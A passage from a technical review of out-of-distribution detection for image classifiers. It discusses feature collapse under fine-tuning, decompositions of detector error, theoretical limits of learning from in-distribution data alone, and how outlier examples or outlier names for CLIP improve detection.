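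The severity of the collapse doesn't predict the errors very well. Measured by ResNet-50's effective rank, colon tissue has the most severe collapse of the eight datasets and rocks have the mildest. Yet ResNet-50 with Mahalanobis distance had an error of 12.7% on colon tissue and 46.5% on rocks, and the difference is even larger for the transformer. Other differences between the datasets may matter more. The rock classifier had only about 1,200 training images, while the colon classifier had almost 47,000. The four datasets with the highest transformer errors also consist of ordinary colour photographs, like many of the outliers, whereas tissue slides and satellite images look very different from such photographs.

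The comparison between the frozen and fine-tuned networks supports the theory better. Fine-tuning increased the far-OOD error on seven of the eight datasets, and on rocks the error rose from 7% to 60%. Learning a narrow task had mostly removed the network's ability to recognise foreign images. Ren and colleagues found the reverse on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where fine-tuning greatly improved near-OOD detection. The frozen network can't replace the fine-tuned one for detecting near outliers, because its average error on the held-back classes was 81%.

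### Keeping what fine-tuning removes

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to give the network a reason to keep the unused features. During training, a frozen DINOv2 acts as a teacher. For each training image they take the teacher's embedding $u(x)$, subtract the average embedding $\mu$, and remove the directions that separate the class means:

$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P_{\text{cls}})(u(x) - \mu)$$

Here $P_{\text{cls}}$ projects onto the directions that separate the classes, so $u_{\text{dom}}$ contains what is left, such as style, lighting and texture. A small extra network $h$ has to predict this remainder from the student's embedding $z$. The total loss is

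$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\big(h(z),\, u_{\text{dom}}(x)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second task. In the earlier example with cats and trucks, the student could no longer shrink the vertical coordinate, because it would need it to match the teacher. After training, Yang and colleagues discard the teacher and the extra network, so the detector takes no longer to run.

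With ResNet-50 and Mahalanobis distance, they report that the average far-OOD error fell from 25.6% to 13.9%. Their detailed results for the eight datasets show a smaller improvement, from 22.5% to 15.6%. The remedy can also increase the error with other scores. With MSP, the far-OOD error on the clothing images rose from 20% to 54%.

For the fine-tuned transformer, the average with Mahalanobis distance barely changed, from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues think this is because the teacher and the student were the same pretrained network, so the teacher had little to add. But the frozen teacher's far-OOD error was only about 1%, so it still had information that the fine-tuned student lacked. An operator could run the frozen network alongside the classifier to catch far outliers, though this would take more compute. Yang and colleagues tested the frozen network only on its own, so it is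 unclear how well the combination would work.

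## What causes the errors that remain, the features or the decision rule?

A detector can miss an outlier because the network gives it the same kind of embedding as an ID image, in which case no score computed from that embedding can separate the two. It can also miss an outlier whose embedding is different, if the score doesn't reflect the difference. Fixing the first problem requires a better network, but fixing the second may only require some information about the outliers. Li and colleagues argue that both failures are common and have no simple fix as long as the detector learns only from ID data. They call this approach misspecified, meaning that it answers a different question from the one users are asking.

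### Unusual features, uncertain labels

Embedding scores such as Mahalanobis distance measure how unusual an image's features are, and logit scores such as MSP measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. The user wants to know whether the image comes from a different distribution. Both kinds of score are often good indicators of this, which is why these detectors work, but they can be wrong.

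Li and colleagues show this with a small convolutional network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the embeddings almost entirely overlapped those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. Fur is enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so training didn't require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs.

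Confidence can fail in the same way. An even smaller network, trained on automobiles and trucks, was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. The opposite mistake occurs with ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. These photographs are ID, but the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the logit scores had AUROCs of around 60%.

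The networks trained on two or three classes are weak evidence about the 2021 detectors, because those detectors started from a network that had already learned to separate thousands of classes. Li and colleagues write that pretraining on images similar to the outliers "softens the misspecification". But they also tested large networks, and MSP on the largest DINOv2 model, ViT-G/14, still accepted 48% of the Textures images as ImageNet-1k objects.

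The category "striped" was especially hard, and detection using logit scores was close to chance on several networks. Some of the striped images accepted as in-distribution may have been accepted correctly, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found a zebra in the category.

### Dividing up the error

To find out how much of the error comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the network's embeddings, using labelled examples of both ID images and the test outliers, and tested it on held-out images. A real detector doesn't have labelled examples of both. The researchers treat the classifier's AUROC, $A_{\text{lin}}$, as the best that any detector could do with those embeddings.

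They also tested how much Mahalanobis distance improves when it uses fewer directions. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, on the ID and outlier embeddings together. They then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC on the outliers in question. Calling this result $A_{\text{PCA}}$, we can write the error of the ordinary Mahalanobis score as

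$$1-A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1-A_{\text{lin}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{PCA}}-A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant directions}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{lin}}-A_{\text{PCA}})}_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose the ordinary score reaches 80%, the version with selected directions 91% and the linear classifier 93%. Of the 20 points of error, 7 would come from indistinguishable features, 11 from irrelevant directions and 2 from other causes.

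With ImageNet-1k as the ID set and ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, selecting directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average across two convolutional networks and two ViTs. For the ViTs, this closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are also meant to reduce the influence of unhelpful directions, but they use only ID data, and they improved detection with the ViTs only a little or made it worse.

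The useful directions also depend on the outliers. For a small ViT, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist. An operator therefore can't expect directions chosen on one test to work on another.

Irrelevant directions also caused much of the error on Textures and iNaturalist. Across 12 networks, the best of six ordinary scores performed much worse than Mahalanobis distance with selected directions. Even for these far outliers, the embeddings contained useful information that the ordinary scores didn't use.

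Larger networks reduced the share of error from indistinguishable features, but only slowly. DINOv2 ViT-G/14 still had more than 5 points of this error on ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues call it irreducible, meaning that no detection method can remove it.

### Is the error really irreducible?

Calling a linear classifier's remaining errors "irreducible" is too strong, because the classifier can only draw a flat boundary. Suppose the embeddings had a single coordinate, with cats within 0.1 of their mean at −1, trucks within 0.1 of their mean at +1, and outliers within 0.1 of 0. A linear classifier can only rank images from left to right or from right to left, so half the ID images end up on the wrong side of the outliers and the AUROC is 50%. Mahalanobis distance separates ID images from outliers perfectly, because every ID image is at most 0.1 from the nearest class mean and every outlier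 is at least 0.9 away.

A linear classifier has much more freedom in hundreds of dimensions, so such an extreme failure is unlikely in practice. But the example shows that even Mahalanobis distance, the score whose error Li and colleagues divide up, can outperform a linear classifier. The 5 points for DINOv2 are better read as an upper estimate of the error caused by what the final embeddings can't distinguish, since a more flexible classifier with enough training examples might do better.

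The estimate also covers only the final embedding, although earlier layers may hold information the last one has lost. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) averaged CLIP's confidence over several layers selected without using outliers. With ImageNet-1k as the ID set, this reduced the average share of outliers accepted from 42.3% to 30.7% for one CLIP transformer. The share fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on Textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on the scene collection SUN.

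Combining layers made little difference for ViTs pretrained with labels, the type used in 2021. *Catalyst* (2026) reports a similar loss of information at a different step. Many networks average a map of features into one vector before classifying, which discards statistics of the map that can improve detection.

Some of the remaining errors come from the labels. Fort and colleagues found a tractor labelled as a truck among the CIFAR-10 images that their CIFAR-100 detector scored as least out-of-distribution. CIFAR-100 has a tractor class, so the detector correctly accepted the image. Many vans are also labelled "automobile" in CIFAR-10 and "bus" in CIFAR-100, and a better network or score could not separate two sets of vans that differ only in their labels.

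### What ID data can't tell a detector

A more general reason for the missing information comes from Bayes' rule. The odds that an image $x$ is an outlier are

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{ID})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{ID})}$$

A detector can learn about $p(x\mid\text{ID})$, the density of ID images, from ID training data, but those data contain no information about $p(x\mid\text{OOD})$, the density of the outliers. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, therefore argue for using the ratio of the two densities, with a stand-in for the unknown outliers.

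Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with one-dimensional data. ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. The best rule scores larger values as more foreign. A detector based only on the ID density scores values as more foreign the farther they are from 0 in either direction, so it also wrongly flags ID values far below 0.

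For a shift of $d$, the best rule has an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The density rule has an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)^2+(1-\Phi(d/\sqrt2))^2$. The last column below shows how the "best" rule performs if the outliers are on the left instead.

| Shift $d$ | Density rule | Rule that expects outliers on the right | Same rule, outliers on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
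| 1 | 63.5% | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 85.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Knowing where the outliers are improves the score by more than 12 points when they are near, but by almost nothing when they are far. A detector can therefore use the wrong criterion and still score almost perfectly on a far-OOD test. The table also shows the risk of relying on a wrong guess about where the outliers are, since the density rule works equally well on both sides.

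Balachandran responds to Li and colleagues and mostly supports them. His proof covers the case where a single Gaussian is fitted to ID data and the outliers have the same spread but a different mean. The detector's AUROC in this case depends only on the distance between the two means, in units of the ID spread, and not on the direction of the shift. A detector that has never seen outliers can't identify the direction that matters.

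For the standard far-OOD pair, his measurements agree with the one-dimensional example. With a ViT on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Mahalanobis distance was within 0.1 points of a linear classifier trained on both groups. When the outliers were newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, a topic close to the ID topics, the best unsupervised score in the comparison reached 59.5%, compared with 88.2% for the supervised classifier.

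Balachandran reported that the gap grows as outliers get more similar to the ID data, but later withdrew the claim. He had measured similarity with a detection score, which made the argument circular, and the correlation almost vanished with an independent measure. In one of his text tests, Mahalanobis distance beat the supervised classifier by 94.0% to 91.8%. The classifier used the network's responses to small disturbances as features instead of the embeddings, so its score was not an upper bound on the performance possible with the embeddings.

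Learning theory makes a similar distinction between near and far outliers. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that detection is impossible to learn in several settings, though they note that some of the conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection isn't always learnable even when ID data and outliers occupy separate regions, because without further assumptions too many boundaries fit the same training data.

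Detection becomes learnable if a gap wider than some known distance $\tau$ separates ID inputs from outliers. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure then amounts to accepting every input within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an outlier, and with enough training examples it accepts nearly all ID inputs.

The rule resembles the nearest-neighbour score, and the result gives some theoretical support for far-OOD detection. But it doesn't guarantee that a network's embeddings have such a gap. In the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, there was no gap between the embeddings of dogs and cats. The number of training examples needed may also be impractically large.

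### Telling the detector about the outliers

If the features are good enough but the score lacks information about the outliers, adding a little of that information should help a lot. Fort and colleagues' few-shot outlier exposure tests this by training a small classifier with a few labelled outliers. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the classifier was a new linear layer on the fine-tuned transformer's embeddings, with 110 outputs, one for each ID or outlier class. The detection score was the total probability of the 100 ID classes.

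With one image per outlier class, Fort and colleagues had only ten outlier images against 50,000 ID images. They repeated each outlier image 500 times so that every outlier class carried as much weight as an ID class. The AUROC rose from 96.2% to 98.7%, so the ten images removed about two thirds of the ranking errors. The AUROC reached 99.5% with ten images per class and 99.7% with 100.

The share of wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.8% to 0.3% without any change to the embeddings. By this measure, at least nine tenths of the Mahalanobis detector's error on this dataset pair came from the decision rule, not the features. This is strong evidence about the 2021 network itself, though only for a near-OOD dataset pair. The test outliers also came from the same ten classes as the examples, so the experiment doesn't show that the new layer would catch other kinds of outlier.

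CLIP can use the names of outliers instead of images. It turns both images and text into vectors and measures how similar they are. With $a(x,t)$ as the exponential of the similarity between image $x$ and name $t$, divided by a small constant (the temperature), the score is

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{ID names}}a(x,t)}{\sum_{t\in\text{ID names}}a(x,t)+\sum_{t\in\text{outlier names}}a(x,t)}$$

Suppose a picture of a house number has a similarity of 0.22 to "clock" and 0.17 to "beaver", and the temperature is 0.01. If these are the only names available, CLIP gives "clock" a probability of 99.3%, because it fits better than "beaver", even though neither fits well. Adding the outlier name "number", with a similarity of 0.28, reduces the combined probability of the two ID names to about 0.2%.

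In Fort and colleagues' experiment, adding the word "number" raised CLIP's AUROC on CIFAR-100 against SVHN from 93.05% to 99.67%. The share of wrongly ranked pairs fell from about 7% to 0.3%, although neither the network nor its features changed. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, adding the ten outlier names raised the AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7%.

The extra names help only if they are informative. When Fort and colleagues used "the opposite of" followed by each CIFAR-100 name, the AUROC was 61.4%, lower than with no outlier names.

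### The right names for hard outliers

Rozumnyi and colleagues tried the same idea on Fi-ImageNet-1k, their set of mislabelled ImageNet photographs. They tested eight CLIP-type models without training any of them on ImageNet. The table shows the share of outliers accepted at the usual 95% threshold. SigLIP2-g did best with the true names.

| Outlier names | How many | Mean of eight models | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP2-g |
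|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 0 | 77.8% | 87.0% | 71.8% |
| Dictionary words unlike any ID class | 5,000 | 74.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |
| Outlier categories suggested by a language model | 500 | 70.2% | 79.7% | 64.6% |
| Close relatives of each ID class, from a language model | about 19,600 | 58.6% | 73.4% | 51.3% |
| True names of the outliers | 522 | 13.8% | 33.6% | 6.0% |

Thousands of unrelated words helped very little. A language model's guesses at 20 close relatives of each class helped much more, and the true names cut the mean error from 58.6% to 13.8%. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that "the representation suffices" and that the list of names is the bottleneck. They treat the error with the true names as a lower bound, since an operator wouldn't know those names in advance.

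The conclusion is convincing for the best models, but the test is biased towards naming. Fi-ImageNet-1k contains only outliers that annotators could identify. The list of true names is also short and has no irrelevant entries, while some of the 19,600 guesses may match ID images and so require a more lenient threshold. Adding the 522 true names to the 19,600 guesses would show how much of the improvement comes from having the right names and how much from having fewer wrong ones.

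The features are also better in some models than in others. CLIP-B/16 accepted a third of the outliers even when given their names, more than five times as many as SigLIP2-g. These models learned from captions, so the result doesn't show that the embeddings of a supervised classifier such as EVA02-L contain the same information.

### Which outliers does a detector have to catch?

One reply to Li and colleagues is that a detector only has to work on the outliers it will encounter. The manufacturer of a food-sorting machine, for example, knows that stones and glass are likely and can photograph some. Fort and colleagues make a similar case for their few-shot method, as they expect teams that need reliable detection to be willing to collect a handful of examples. Developers who retrain a system regularly can also add each outlier it catches to the training data.

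Li and colleagues agree that an extra class for "anything else" is the most natural repair if its examples resemble later outliers. They think this condition is often unrealistic, for example in self-driving cars, where each outlier may differ from the last. Their own network with such a class was good at flagging bottles but not hamsters, which gives the objection some experimental support.

Using known outliers can reduce classification accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about outliers, its accuracy on altered or differently sourced images of the ID classes fell by more than 10%. Fort and colleagues' method should avoid this loss because it adds a separate layer, and the original classifier can still choose the labels.

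A detector can be prepared for expected outliers and still catch others. When Rozumnyi and colleagues combined the dictionary words with the close relatives from the language model, the mean error on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 58.8%, almost the same as with the relatives alone. On some other sets, including NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, the combined list did better than either part. An operator could also run a distance score alongside a classifier trained on known outliers, though the two would need a joint threshold to keep false alarms down.

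A different objection is that users may not need to know where an image came from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a safety monitor exists to discard wrong predictions, so researchers should judge it by how many it discards. By that standard, a detector should accept a blurred photo of a dog if the classifier labels it correctly, and flag an ordinary in-distribution photo if the classifier gets it wrong. Label uncertainty, which Li and colleagues consider the wrong thing to measure, is then much closer to what the user wants. But a confident prediction on a real outlier is still a failure, because every label the classifier could give it is wrong.
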